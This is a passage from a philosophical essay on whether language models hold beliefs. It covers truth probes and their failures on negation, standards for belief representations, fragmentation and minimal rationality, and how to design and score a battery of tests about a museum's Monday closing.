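Interpretationists reply that nobody could build Block's machine. The right answer to "And on Tuesday?" depends on what came before, so the machine's table needs an entry for every possible history of the conversation. If a visitor can choose among a thousand questions at each turn, two turns need a million entries. Twenty-seven turns need 10⁸¹, which is more than the usual estimate of the number of atoms in the observable universe. Dennett emphasised this combinatorial explosion. A machine that fits into a room has to produce its answers by reusing a far smaller stock of parts. Interpretationists therefore take consistent answers to enough unforeseen questions as excellent evidence of the inner organisation that Block's machine lacks.

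Block said that his argument needs the machine to be logically possible, not feasible. Like the balsa-wood figure, the machine is meant to test what a view implies. Similarly, nobody can forge a banknote atom for atom, but such a copy would still be a forgery, because a genuine note has to come from the bank.

Representationalists can also use the reply to support their own view. If the size of the table matters because it forces real machines to have a certain inner organisation, then the organisation seems to be what people care about. A pure interpretationist has to reply that the organisation merely explains how a believer manages to behave like one. The argument from size also works only for long and unpredictable tests, since a small table could hold the answers to eight museum questions.

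### Four standards for an inner state

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) set out the conditions an inner state of a language model must meet to count as a belief. They doubted that behaviour alone could reveal a model's beliefs, partly because the usual incentives for honesty don't work on a model. An economist can encourage a forecaster to be honest by paying her 1 − (1 − *x*)² dollars if an event happens and 1 − *x*² if it doesn't, where *x* is the probability she announces. If she is 60 per cent confident, she expects 76 cents for saying so and 67 cents for claiming to be 90 per cent confident. A model cannot receive the money and may have no use for it. But researchers can record every number inside a model and change any of them, which nobody can do with a person.

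As a model processes a sentence, each layer computes a new vector, called an activation, for each token. Herrmann and Levinstein ask whether some pattern in these activations marks a sentence as true or false, and whether the model uses that pattern to generate text. They judge a candidate pattern by its accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use, all of which are matters of degree.

An accurate tag is usually right on subjects where the model ought to know the answer, such as whether Paris is the capital of France. Herrmann and Levinstein require accuracy because true beliefs should help explain why a model does so well. Researchers can therefore test accuracy only on settled questions, not on claims such as "Keynesian economics is broadly correct". The requirement still allows for false beliefs, because once researchers know from easy cases which pattern marks truths, they can look for the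 same pattern when the model reads a false statement about the museum.

Coherence means that the tags fit together as beliefs should. "The cup is to the right of the dog" should get the same tag as "the dog is to the left of the cup". "Paris is not in France" should get the opposite tag from "Paris is in France". The method of reading the tag should also work on combinations such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author". This is consistency among the model's inner states rather than its answers. A model could pass the museum test while its tags for the same sentences were inconsistent, which would suggest that something else had produced the answers.

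Uniformity requires a model to use the same code for truth across subjects, such as the locations of cities and the sizes of numbers. A model would fail this standard if a high value on some scale meant "true" for cities and "false" for numbers. Herrmann and Levinstein admit that they include the standard partly because a uniform code would help researchers read off a model's opinion where nobody knows the right answer. They accept that a model with a code that varied more between subjects would have beliefs in some sense.

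Block's machine most plainly fails the standard of use. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine asking a model whether to carry an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple in the rain. It recommends the umbrella, and researchers then push its activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity. If the model now recommends the newspaper, that is evidence that it had been using its internal tag for whether the claim is true. In their other example, the researchers do the same to "75 is bigger than 50", and the model advises a thrifty customer to buy the 75-dollar record player "because it is cheaper".

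Herrmann and Levinstein describe a real experiment of this kind by Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark (2023), who asked a model whether statements were true or false and compared its performance before and after swapping the encodings that seemed to mark truth and falsity. A systematic drop in performance is evidence that the model uses those encodings, but mainly to answer "true" or "false". Beliefs also have to guide other tasks, such as planning trips and booking taxis.

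### Why coherence alone will not find a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein argue that researchers can't identify belief by searching a model's activations for the most coherent pattern, because too many other structures are coherent, or nearly so. Their examples include being true in a particular imaginary world, being believed by most Westerners, and being both true and easy to verify. A model trained on human writing could well track all of these.

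More demanding tests would rule out some of these tags. A tag for "true and easy to verify" would apply to neither "the number of stars in the Milky Way is even" nor "the number of stars in the Milky Way is odd", since neither can be verified, though one must be true. A tag for majority opinion among Westerners can break the rule for "and", because most Westerners might believe each of two claims without most of them believing both.

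Coherence tests cannot distinguish truth from truth in an imaginary world. If a novel describes a town whose museum closes on Tuesdays, a tag for "true in the novel" obeys every rule of logic. Ten independent statements about the museum can be true or false in 1,024 combinations. Each combination gives a coherent set of tags for all their negations and conjunctions, so coherence is no reason to prefer one combination to another. Checking the tags against known facts narrows the choice, and evidence of use helps show whether the model relies on the tags at all.

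### Probes that failed on "not"

The trouble had already appeared in practice. To train a probe for truth, researchers feed a model many true and false sentences, record its activations at some layer, and label each record "true" or "false". The probe never sees the sentences. In its simplest form it computes

*s* = *w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*a*ₙ + *b*

where the *a*'s are the model's activations and training sets the *w*'s and *b*. The probe labels a sentence true if *s* is above zero. If it also labels new sentences correctly, researchers take this as evidence that the model represents their truth.

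Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell (2023) trained slightly more complex probes and got high accuracy, but their data included sentences like "Penguins can fly" and no negations like "Penguins cannot fly". In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) added negated sentences. On a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60, about what guessing achieves, even when the probes had been trained on some other negated sentences. The original probes had therefore not detected truth in general. On sentences without "not", a probe can score well by detecting that Paris is associated with "capital of France", but the two are just as strongly associated in "Paris is not the capital of France".

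Collin Burns and colleagues (2022) had tried to do without labels by making consistency itself the search criterion. They took pairs made up of a sentence and its negation, and trained a probe to give each member a probability of being true. If *p* is the probability for the sentence and *q* the probability for its negation, the training made this quantity as small as possible:

(*p* − (1 − *q*))² + min(*p*, *q*)²

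The first term penalises probabilities that fail to add up to 1. A probe that gives both sentences 0.9 scores 1.45, and one that gives them 0.9 and 0.1 scores 0.01. Without the second term, a probe could score 0 by giving every sentence 0.5; with it, that probe scores 0.25. But a probe that gives 0.1 and 0.9 also scores 0.01, so the criterion does not distinguish truth from falsity. It also does not distinguish truth from "true in the novel", since one sentence of each pair is true in the novel and the other is false. Levinstein and Herrmann found that this method, too, was fragile when they rephrased sentences with negations.

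Later work improved the probes and suggested what had gone wrong. Lennart Bürger and colleagues (2024) found that the models they studied used two directions for truth, a general one (*G*) and one that flips when a sentence contains "not" (*F*). Truth moves the activations along *G* + *F* in an affirmative sentence and along *G* − *F* in a negated one. If *G* and *F* are equally long and at right angles, then *G* + *F* and *G* − *F* are also at right angles, and a probe trained only on affirmative sentences will do no better than chance on negated ones. According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), Bürger and colleagues' classifier classified 94 per cent of clear truths and falsehoods correctly, using activations from layer 12 of Llama-3-8B, a fairly small model.

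*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports that probes trained on simple statements can also handle logical variations on them, and gives preliminary evidence that only capable models have consistent truth directions. It leaves open whether models use these directions when they produce an answer. If they don't, a representationalist has found only something the model could have used but didn't.

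### The 2026 test of all four standards

Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) applied the four standards together in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*. They placed linear probes on the residual stream and on single attention heads in standard language models. The residual stream is the running vector for each token, to which every layer adds its results. An attention head is a small component that carries information from earlier tokens to later ones. Their probes were "controlled", which in this field usually means that researchers test the same sort of probe on arbitrary labels to check whether it could have learned the labels without finding anything in the model.

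In large models, the probes distinguished truths from falsehoods well. Steering, or pushing the activations along the direction a probe had found, reliably changed the models' later behavior. Probes trained on sentences from varied subjects found truth directions that held across those subjects. The results were particularly encouraging for single heads. Coherence was only moderate across the models. Mendozza and Søgaard measured it with calibrated probes, whose outputs should work as probabilities, and by testing probes on datasets other than their training data.

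These findings are compatible, since coherence is a stricter requirement than accuracy. Suppose a probe assigns a probability of 0.95 to "the museum is closed on Mondays" and 0.3 to "the museum is open on Mondays". With a cut-off at 0.5, it classifies both correctly, but the probabilities add up to 1.25, and coherence allows no more than 1. Steering can also succeed without coherent probabilities, because it only has to move the model's behaviour in the right direction.

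Occasional errors also lower coherence more than accuracy. If a probe is right 90 per cent of the time and its errors are independent, its verdicts on a sentence and its negation will be opposite, as they should be, in 82 per cent of pairs (0.9² + 0.1²). For two true sentences and their conjunction, the three verdicts will be consistent about 75 per cent of the time. These figures are hypothetical, but they show that high accuracy can accompany moderate coherence even if nothing is wrong with the model. The errors may come from the probe, just as a faulty thermometer can give inconsistent readings of a steady temperature. A moderate coherence score is therefore weak evidence that the models' own states are incoherent.

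Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that their results fit some standard accounts of belief, such as minimal functionalism, and support the view that language models can have attitudes to propositions if those accounts are right. That condition matters because steering shows that the state affects behaviour, while Herrmann and Levinstein require it to affect behaviour in the way a belief would. If steering changed the model's verdict on "the museum is closed on Mondays" but not its travel plans, the state would control the model's verdicts without meeting that requirement.

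### Reading whole attitudes

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, David Chalmers proposes explaining AI systems through their attitudes to propositions, including beliefs, goals, degrees of belief and suppositions. This requires recovering much more than a true-or-false tag. Finding the active concepts is not enough, because a model in which *kill* and *humans* are both active might be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Researchers also need to identify the model's attitude to the proposition. A model that represents that banks often deny loans to a certain group might believe this, have it as a goal, or be supposing it for the sake of argument. Chalmers's long-term aim is "thought logging", a running record of a system's most relevant attitudes. While the museum model plans a trip, its log might show that it judges the museum to be closed on Mondays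 and has the goal of getting the visitor inside.

Chalmers also distinguishes attitudes that are active now from those that could become active. He suggests that a neural network's activations hold its active judgements and its weights (the strengths of its connections) hold its standing beliefs. Truth probes read activations, so they detect at most what a model judges while it processes a particular sentence. Testing consistency by asking about the museum in many separate conversations reveals more about the standing belief.

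Chalmers's "generalised" attitudes, like quasi-beliefs, leave open whether AI systems have minds. He also expects that researchers may have to replace "belief" and "desire" with more exact categories as they learn more. A representationalist could accept this and still hope that some of the new categories turn out to be close to belief.

### Friedman and Duede's objection

Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, think that this kind of research starts at the wrong level. They mainly object that probes cannot rule out rival explanations of their results. One rival is acceptance, which the philosopher Michael Bratman distinguished from belief in 1992. Someone who accepts a claim treats it as settled when deciding how to act, whether or not they believe it. A tour operator may think that a museum is probably open on Mondays but still plan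 as if it were closed, because taking forty people to a closed museum would be a disaster.

Acceptances guide behaviour, can concern any subject, and have to be fairly coherent, so they could satisfy much the same standards as beliefs. Philosophers distinguish the two by how they vary. Belief responds to evidence and stays much the same across contexts, whereas acceptance changes with the practical stakes. The tour operator, for example, will tell a cyclist who is passing anyway, and so has little to lose, that the museum is worth a try on Monday. To find out which state a model is in, a researcher has to vary the evidence and the stakes and observe the model's behaviour. Friedman and Duede doubt that a probe trained on sentences labelled "true" and "false" can detect the difference. They make the same point about fragmentation, since a researcher can detect a belief that a model uses only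 in some contexts only by testing the model in those contexts.

A probe's findings also depend on the labels researchers choose. In one series of experiments, models learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of moves alone, and researchers probed them for a representation of the board. The results differed greatly depending on whether the researchers labelled the squares by colour (black or white) or by player (mine or yours). Similarly, labels for truth might work less well than labels for "widely believed by experts".

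Friedman and Duede borrow an argument from neuroscience, where John Krakauer and colleagues (2017) complained that researchers studied circuits before they knew what the circuits were for. For example, some electric fish alter their electric fields when they meet so that their signals don't jam each other. Researchers had worked out this response in detail by applying signals to the whole fish. They realised only after watching the fish hunt that such signals mostly serve communication, and that prey produces narrower ones. When they applied narrow signals, they discovered a filtering mechanism they had missed.

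For language models, Friedman and Duede recommend varying the training and instructions, the prompts, the available tools and the earlier conversation. They also ask for severe tests, which a model would almost certainly fail if the hypothesis about it were false. One of their examples is an experiment in which Jiayi Geng and colleagues (2025) asked models for their views, for instance on banning single-use plastics, and had them choose between disposable and reusable utensils. The models then debated or read about the subject and answered the same questions again. Both their stated views and their choices had shifted. Friedman and Duede stress that this result is useful even if the models believe nothing.

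Their objection to present-day truth probes is sound, because researchers label the training sentences by what is true rather than by what the model believes, and need to use its behaviour to find out where it is mistaken. But researchers could also record activations while varying the stakes, so the objection does not favour behaviour over inner states in general. Behavioural experiments can also make some progress in distinguishing acceptance from belief. Smolin and Wilder found that a single number predicted both capable models' stated probabilities and their decisions at four levels of caution. A steady degree of belief should produce this pattern, whereas the tour operator's acceptance, which depends on the size of the party, would have fitted it much less well.

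### What the museum test adds

For a pure interpretationist, a thorough enough test settles whether the museum model has the belief, even if researchers never find an inner state behind its answers. Friedman and Duede are more cautious. They think researchers can answer most of the practical questions about trusting and controlling models by testing them across varied situations, but they don't claim that behaviour settles whether models have beliefs. They still see a place for research on inner mechanisms, and think these tests help researchers identify which ones are worth looking for.

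Representationalists treat the model's consistent answers as evidence of a common cause, and they can test for that cause directly. Researchers would first look for a state that seems to carry the proposition that the museum is closed on Mondays. They would weaken it, without telling the model anything new, and repeat the eight items in fresh conversations. If the model now accepts the school class, offers Monday for the taxi and no longer suggests Monday to the decorators, while its advice about trains and restaurants stays the same, then one state was helping to produce all the museum answers. Changing a single entry in Block's machine could not have that effect. The researchers have to alter something specific to the museum, because a change along a general truth direction might also affect the model's answers about trains. Researchers studying implanted facts have begun to combine probes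 with behavioural tests, though they put the claim into the model themselves.

The hardest case for representationalists would be a model that passed every behavioural test but in which researchers could find no inner state corresponding to the belief. Representationalists could deny that the model had the belief, or suspect that the researchers had looked for the wrong kind of state. That suspicion would be reasonable, because early truth probes missed whatever information the model had about negated sentences when researchers trained the probes on too narrow a set of examples. A belief about a museum may also take a form that no linear probe can detect.

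## How many consequences a belief must support

People draw some consequences of their beliefs and miss others. A woman who knows that a museum is closed on Mondays may still go there on a Monday because she has forgotten what day it is. Nobody would conclude from one such mistake that she never believed it, but people would begin to doubt it if she went every Monday for a year. When a language model draws some consequences of a claim and misses others, a tester has to decide which of these cases it resembles, and whether counting its mistakes is enough to tell.

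### All the consequences, or none

Deductive closure means believing everything that follows logically from what one believes. Jaakko Hintikka adopted it in *Knowledge and Belief* (1962), an early and influential logic of belief, because it makes such a logic much easier to work with. No real believer could satisfy it, because any belief has infinitely many consequences. Cherniak (1981), in *Minimal Rationality*, points out that most of them are too long for anyone to state in a lifetime. They include every truth of logic, since a truth of logic follows from anything. Philosophers call this difficulty the problem of logical omniscience. *Fragmentation and Representation Processing* distinguishes the ideal of a logically omniscient thinker, who knows every necessary truth, from that of a deductively omniscient one, who knows everything that follows from her beliefs.

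Cherniak notes that even a creature with the resources of the whole galaxy, and all the time until the heat death of the universe, could not satisfy closure. The requirement therefore excludes every language model as well as every human.

A milder rule would require a believer to infer only the useful consequences of a belief, but Cherniak thinks this is still far too strict. Many mathematicians have accepted the axioms of arithmetic without knowing whether Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, follows from them, even though they very much wanted to know.

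The assent theory, as Cherniak calls it, is at the other extreme. It holds that a person believes exactly those statements she would affirm, whether or not she infers anything from them or acts on them. A child who has memorised a sentence in a language she doesn't speak would count as believing it if she said yes when somebody read it out.

Cherniak objects that beliefs, as the assent theory describes them, would be useless for predicting what people do. In an Arthur Conan Doyle story, Sherlock Holmes wants to find a photograph that an opponent has hidden. He has Watson throw a smoke bomb into the room and shout "fire", and the opponent runs to the hiding place. Holmes could predict this because he assumed that she wanted to keep the photograph and believed that fire would destroy it. On the assent theory, he could have predicted only what she would say about fires and photographs.

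### Mrs T and the point of no return

Atomists such as Fodor come close to requiring no consequences, because they deny that any particular inference helps to fix a belief's content. They can defend this view by pointing to the role of background beliefs. A model that believes the museum is closed on Mondays but is wrong about the date will miss one consequence of that belief. If it loses more of its background beliefs, it will miss more consequences, even though its belief about the museum hasn't changed. The missing consequences may therefore show only that the model lacks other beliefs.

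This is a good defence against any single failure, but it is much less convincing when someone has lost nearly all the related knowledge. Stephen Stich described such a case in *Some Evidence Against Narrow Causal Accounts of Belief*, a chapter of his 1983 book. Mrs T, a real person who had worked for his family, was deeply shocked as a young woman by the assassination of President McKinley in 1901. In her sixties she would still explain its effect on the politics of the day. In her seventies she began to lose her memory. She forgot where she had put her knitting, then how the Senate differs from the House of Representatives, then what a president does. A few weeks before her death she could still say that McKinley had been assassinated, but she did not know whether he was alive or dead, what an assassination is, or what dying is.

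Nearly everyone Stich asked said that, late in her illness, Mrs. T no longer believed that McKinley had been assassinated. Stich used the case against the narrow causal account, which identifies a belief by how it would interact with other possible mental states, perceptions and behaviour. He assumed for the sake of argument that the illness erased her memories but left her reasoning intact. If someone restored her belief that assassinated people die, the one sentence she retained, "McKinley was assassinated", would still lead her to conclude that he was dead. The narrow causal account therefore implies that she had the belief until the end.

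An atomist of Fodor's kind need not agree. If a thought is about assassinations because it is causally connected to them, Mrs T may have lost that connection too, since she would no longer recognise an assassination if she saw one. If the connection survives through her past or through other people's use of the word, the atomist has to say that she still believes what she says. He can add that people who deny this are really judging how little she understands, but that is awkward to say of someone who doesn't know that the president is dead.

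Stich's milder cases suggest that there was no particular moment when Mrs T stopped believing it. It would be absurd to pick the day she forgot the length of a president's term, and no other day is a much better candidate. Stich imagines scientists of the future who agree with us that the airship *Hindenburg* exploded because it was filled with hydrogen, but whose other beliefs about hydrogen differ radically from ours. Most people without a philosophical theory to defend want to say both yes and no when asked whether these scientists share our belief. The same answer would presumably have been right about Mrs T for a long time.

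Some philosophers hold that vague words have exact boundaries that nobody can discover. Even if "believes" has such a boundary, a tester could not use it as a pass mark.

Some losses matter more than others, even though there is no exact moment at which Mrs T lost the belief. If she had forgotten only that assassinated people die, and kept everything she knew about Congress, that would have damaged her belief more than forgetting a hundred senators.

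### Some of the useful inferences

Cherniak proposes a condition between these extremes, that a believer must make some, but not necessarily all, of the sound inferences from her beliefs that appear useful to her. What appears useful depends on her desires and on her beliefs, which may be false. Imagine someone who supposedly believes that the dam will break if it rains, that it is raining, and that she is standing below the dam. She doesn't want to drown. On this view, if she never draws conclusions like "the dam will break", however obvious and urgent, she has no beliefs at all. The same is true if she makes only valid but useless inferences, such as "it is raining and it is raining".

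Cherniak argues that a believer can miss most consequences of her beliefs without being at fault, because spending time on sound but pointless inferences would be irrational and sometimes insane. In his view, she needs to make only some of the inferences that are useful and feasible for her to count as a believer, though she ought to make all of them to be fully rational in practice.

A believer must also avoid doing too many things that her beliefs and desires make inappropriate. Otherwise, a creature that behaved at random would eventually do enough to qualify for any set of beliefs. For the same reason, someone who answers "no" to every question about opening hours hasn't shown a belief about Mondays.

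Daniel Dennett had asked what could guide the choice of a standard short of perfection, since any cut-off seemed arbitrary to him. Cherniak replies that the psychology of the particular believer guides it. An inference is feasible for a person if she can make it with the time, memory and skill she has, and people have a rough working knowledge of which inferences others find easy. Failing to make an easy inference counts against her, but failing to make one that would take longer than the life of the universe does not. Smets and Solaki likewise treat feasibility as a matter for experiment, since people have limited time to carry out steps of deduction and the steps take effort.

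Cherniak also takes human memory into account, applying a stricter standard to beliefs a person is currently considering than to those merely stored in memory. If a man is thinking both that his landlord will be angry if he plays the trumpet and that he is playing the trumpet, it would be very strange if he could not conclude that the landlord will be angry. But missing that conclusion is an ordinary lapse if he has not yet brought the two thoughts together.

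For a language model, the text of the conversation is rather like the beliefs a person is currently considering. A model that has just read that the museum is closed on Mondays and that 19 October is a Monday, and still admits the class that day, has made a worse mistake than one that had to retrieve both facts from its training. But if a tester states the closing day in the conversation, she is testing whether the model can draw the inference, and no longer whether it already believed the museum was closed on Mondays.

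She has to check this because her own sense of what is easy may mislead her. Cherniak's companion paper, *Feasible Inferences* (1981), concludes that argument alone cannot show that all agents share much of the human ordering of inferences from easy to hard. For any particular inference, an agent could be unable to make it, but no agent could be unable to make every inference. Most people would struggle to put the museum's opening hours into Finnish, but a large model does so at once. A person can find the weekday of a given date by glancing at a calendar, while a model without tools may have to work it out, and may do better if it can write down the steps before it answers.

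### Why "all the obvious ones" is not a halfway house

It is tempting to strengthen Cherniak's rule and say that a believer must draw all the obvious consequences and may miss the others. Elga and Rayo (2021), in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, show that no single, unified body of belief can meet this demand without meeting a far stronger one. Let *q*(*A*) be how confident someone is of *A*, on a scale from 0 to 1. If *A* obviously entails *B*, she should be at least as confident of *B* as of *A*. Now take a long proof in which each line obviously entails the next:

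*q*(*A*₁) ≤ *q*(*A*₂) ≤ … ≤ *q*(*A*ₙ)

It follows that *q*(*A*₁) ≤ *q*(*A*ₙ), even if *A*ₙ is a theorem that took centuries to find. Anyone who gets every small step right must also get the large step from *A*₁ to *A*ₙ right, so the rule reintroduces most of deductive closure.

They illustrate the gap between competence and omniscience with a bet that Professor Moriarty's associate offers Watson. It costs £5 and pays £100 if the following is true, where *S* means that it is sunny and *W* that it is windy:

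((*S* and not *W*) or *S*) and (not (*W* and *S*) and ((*S* and *W*) or *W*))

At first Watson thinks the statement has a fair chance of being true, and the bet looks worth taking if that chance is above 5 per cent. Then he works through the parts. The first bracket is true exactly when it is sunny, and the last exactly when it is windy. The middle bracket rules out both at once, so the statement is a contradiction, and Watson keeps his £5. He already understood "and", "or" and "not", but he had to work through the parts to see the contradiction.

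The argument doesn't refute Cherniak's rule, because the rule never requires a thinker to make all the obvious inferences, so the thinker may miss any step in the chain. Elga and Rayo do require all of them, but only for the sentences a thinker is attending to. Each step in Watson's reasoning makes another piece of logical information available to him. Describing him this way requires Elga and Rayo to give up the idea that one body of belief guides everything he does.

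### Believing in some situations and not in others

Fragmentation began with David Lewis's "Logic for Equivocators" (1982), in which he recalled having believed that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east to west, that the railway nearby ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. Lewis wrote that his body of belief "appears now as one consistent corpus, now as another". Egan's *Fragmented Models of Belief* describes how such a person would behave. On Nassau Street he points across the street when asked for north, and on the train he points along the track. He never acts on all three beliefs at once, because he has two sets of beliefs, each consistent, and the situation determines which he uses.

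The same idea explains why people sometimes miss consequences of what they believe. A friend of Egan's was watching a film when a storm cut off the electricity, so the friend went upstairs to check email on a computer that needed the same electricity. Embarrassment afterwards suggests that the friend had known this all along but hadn't used the knowledge. In another of Egan's examples, Lucille can't name the youngest von Trapp child in *The Sound of Music*, but when asked whether it is Gretl, she says "yes, of course". If a test included only one of these two questions, its result could depend on which one.

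A fragment need not correspond to a place or a time. Robert Stalnaker, who developed the view alongside Lewis, described a chess player who plays well but cannot explain his strategy. In Egan's version, the player gives his friends sincere but terrible advice while winning his own game, so his moves and his advice have to draw on different beliefs at the same moment.

Elga and Rayo (2019), in *Fragmentation and information access*, record such differences in an access table, which lists kinds of occasion and the information a person can use on each. In their example, Jack can answer at once when asked where Beatrice Ogden lives, which is apartment 23-H, but he can't answer when asked who lives in 23-H. This fits neither the simple claim that Jack believes she lives there, which implies that he can answer both questions, nor its denial, which implies that he can answer neither.

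If a tester may invent a new fragment for every failed item, she can attribute any belief to anything, and her access table merely repeats the results. Egan insists that some pattern of behaviour must count against attributing a belief. Elga and Rayo require the kinds of occasion to be fine enough to capture most of what the subject does and broad enough to describe it systematically. On his blog, Wolfgang Schwarz calls fragmentation "a crude simplification", though he finds it promising for cases such as overlooking an easy checkmate, where the player has the information but cannot access it.

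Eric Schwitzgebel treats these cases differently in "In-Between Believing" (2001). He argues that a person may have some of the dispositions that go with a belief and lack others, so that neither "she believes it" nor "she doesn't" is right. He thinks we should then describe only what she is disposed to do. Egan is unsure how much this differs from fragmentation, but the two accounts differ over gradual forgetting. Jack reliably recalls the information when he hears the name, so an access table describes him well. In the middle years of her decline, there may have been no kind of situation in which Mrs T's old belief was fully available to her, so in-between belief seems to describe her better.

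### One record and seven verdicts

Suppose a tester gives a model each of the eight museum items several times, in fresh conversations, and gets the same results every time. The model says that visitors can't get in on the first day of the working week. It marks "the museum is open on Mondays" as false, denies that the museum is open seven days a week, and denies that today could be Monday if the museum is open. It also turns away the school class on 19 October. But it tells the decorators to come on a Wednesday, schedules the museum visit for the Monday of the three-day stay, and books the taxi for Monday instead of Thursday.

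She has made three further checks. The model has all the background beliefs the items require. When she tells it the closing day at the start of a conversation, it gets the three failed items right, so it can make the inferences. And because all five correct answers amount to "no", she has checked that the model doesn't reject everything by asking about a class on Tuesday 20 October, which it accepts.

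| Standard | Does the model believe that the museum is closed on Mondays? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Deductive closure | No | It misses a consequence of the belief |
| Davidson's holism | Yes, if its other beliefs about museums and weekdays are mostly true | Isolated errors are tolerable against a large, mostly correct background |
| Minimal rationality | Possibly | It draws some useful inferences, but also acts inappropriately |
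| Graded inferential role | To a degree between 0.36 and 0.83 | The score depends on the weights |
| Fragmentation | Yes when answering questions about opening, no when arranging things | The failures all occur on one kind of occasion |
| In-between belief | Neither yes nor no | It has some of the dispositions and lacks others |
| Atomism | The record can't settle it | The belief depends on a state that the answers only hint at |

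Cherniak's conditions for minimal rationality don't support a firmer verdict, because he offers them as necessary for belief and leaves open whether they are sufficient. How much the wrong bookings count against the model is a matter of judgement, though sending a paying visitor to a locked door seems highly inappropriate.

The graded score is 0.63 if every item has the same weight. It falls to 0.36 if the three failed items count triple and rises to 0.83 if the five passed items do. This weighting comes from a score for possessing a concept, and applying it to a belief stretches it beyond its original purpose. The model seems to have an excellent grasp of *closed* and *Monday*, since it handles all eight items when given the closing day, but it makes only partial use of the belief.

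### Why five out of eight is the wrong answer

None of the seven standards sets a pass mark. Only the graded score uses the count of five out of eight directly, provided all items have equal weight. A second model could also get five out of eight by passing the items on the decorators, the stay, the taxi and the class, plus one of the logical questions, while still answering that the museum is open on Mondays. This model would resemble Stalnaker's chess player. It would be the better choice for someone who needed a taxi but the worse one for someone who wanted to know the opening hours.

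The tester could also raise the first model's score without learning anything. If she added twelve more rewordings and the model passed them all, it would have 17 out of 20, or 85 per cent. A belief has endless consequences, so there is no natural total of which a believer must get a fixed share right.

Extra rewordings add little evidence because their results are not independent. Suppose a model without the belief would pass any given item half the time. If the five items were independent, it would pass all five only one time in 32. But the first four items require little more than the words "closed on Mondays" and elementary logic. If a model that passes one of those four always passes the other three, the five passes count as only two independent ones, and a model without the belief would pass all five one time in four.

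Distance matters too, meaning how many further beliefs and steps lie between the belief and the consequence. Imagine a believer who gets each step right 90 per cent of the time. She passes a one-step item 90 per cent of the time and a three-step item 73 per cent of the time. Imagine also that a model without the belief passes the one-step item 60 per cent of the time, by staying close to familiar wording, and the three-step item 20 per cent of the time. The odds that the model has the belief then change as follows:

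| Item | After a pass, multiply the odds by | After a failure, multiply the odds by |
|---|---|---|
| One step | 1.5 | 0.25 |
| Three steps | 3.6 | 0.34 |

The figures are invented, but the pattern will hold whenever items about distant consequences are hard for models that hold the belief and much harder for models that don't. Passing a distant item is then stronger evidence for the belief than passing a near one, and failing a near item is stronger evidence against it than failing a distant one. A single total score loses these differences because it counts all items equally.

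Some consequences are also more central than others. Mrs T would probably have called "McKinley was not assassinated" false, and could have passed any number of similar items. People deny that she believed McKinley was assassinated because she had lost the connection between assassination and death. Cherniak leaves open whether every believer must be able to make some core set of obvious inferences, but a tester can still see that keeping visitors away from the door is more central to "closed" than finding a convenient day for decorators. In the first model's record, the wrong taxi is therefore a worse failure than the wrong day for painting.

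The strongest reason not to report only a score is that the model failed exactly the three items, out of eight, that asked it to arrange something. If three failures were distributed at random, they would fall on those three items once in 56 times. Fragmentation explains this pattern, which a score of 0.63 does not show. The best conclusion from these results is that the model believes the museum is closed on Mondays when it answers questions about opening, but does not use that belief when it makes arrangements.

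Once the tester has sorted the items by kind and by distance from the belief, the pass rate on independent items within a group is informative, and she can choose a threshold to suit her purpose. Cherniak compares the vagueness of belief with that of "fragile", a word we can use to warn a guest not to sit on an antique chair without knowing how many kilograms it would bear.

### Designing the battery

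With only one item of each kind, a tester can't tell an occasional error from a consistent failure, so a battery needs several. If a model passes one item, its true pass rate for items of that kind could be as low as 5 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent level of confidence. If it passes ten out of ten independent items, the rate is unlikely to be below 74 per cent (0.74 to the power of ten is about 0.05). Four kinds with ten items each would make a battery of forty. Ten rewordings of one question are not ten independent items, so the tester should score them together.

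Jack and Lucille suggest kinds of questions that a list of logical consequences would miss. The tester can ask which day the museum closes, which museum in the town closes on Mondays, and whether this museum closes on Mondays. A person or a model may have the information but be able to answer only some of these questions. The tester should also include questions to which a believer would answer yes, such as the one about the class on Tuesday, and questions that would detect a belief that the museum closes on a different day.

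Before she counts a failure against the model, she needs to know which items it can do. She can state the closing day in the prompt and drop the items that the model still fails, since those measure its skill at reasoning or planning. She also needs to check that the belief is useful for the task. When a traveller asks for a plan, the closing day is relevant, so a model that holds the belief should take it into account. If he asks only about the architecture, the model has no need to mention the opening hours.

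Results for different kinds of consequence should be kept separate, at least until someone has a particular use for the model and can say how much each kind matters. If the first round suggests a boundary between fragments, the tester should write it down and test it on fresh items. She might ask the museum model to schedule a public lecture in the galleries, draft a week's itinerary and answer new questions about admission. If it fails the planning tasks and passes the questions again, the boundary has some predictive value. If the new failures occur on both sides of the boundary, she has no good reason to speak of fragments and should say that the model is somewhere in between.

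## What else could produce consistent answers

A model might pass a well-designed battery of questions without believing that the museum is closed on Mondays. Its training text may have contained all the right answers, or the model may have been playing a guide who knows the opening hours. The tester therefore has to consider how likely the model would have been to give the same answers without the belief.

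### Belief against a rival

A likelihood ratio puts a number on this:

likelihood ratio = Pr(answers, if the model has the belief) ÷ Pr(answers, if a rival explanation holds)

The tester multiplies her original odds that the model has the belief by this ratio, so a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged. The table below uses invented figures. In this example, a model with the belief has a 0.9 chance of answering any one question correctly. The rival explanation is that the model lacks the belief and has memorised separate answers. Before the test, the tester thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the model has the belief, which means odds of 1 to 4.

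| The five questions | Chance of five right answers with the belief | Chance under memorisation | Ratio | 20 per cent becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training text already contains the answers | 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59 | 0.85⁵ ≈ 0.44 | 1.3 | 25 per cent |
| New and independent | 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59 | 0.3⁵ ≈ 0.002 | 243 | 98 per cent |
| New, but all five stand or fall together | 0.9 | 0.3 | 3 | 43 per cent |

The model gives five right answers in every row. If the answers are in the training text, a model that has memorised them does almost as well as one that believes the claim, so the test provides almost no evidence of belief. In the last row, the five questions are dependent, so they count as one.

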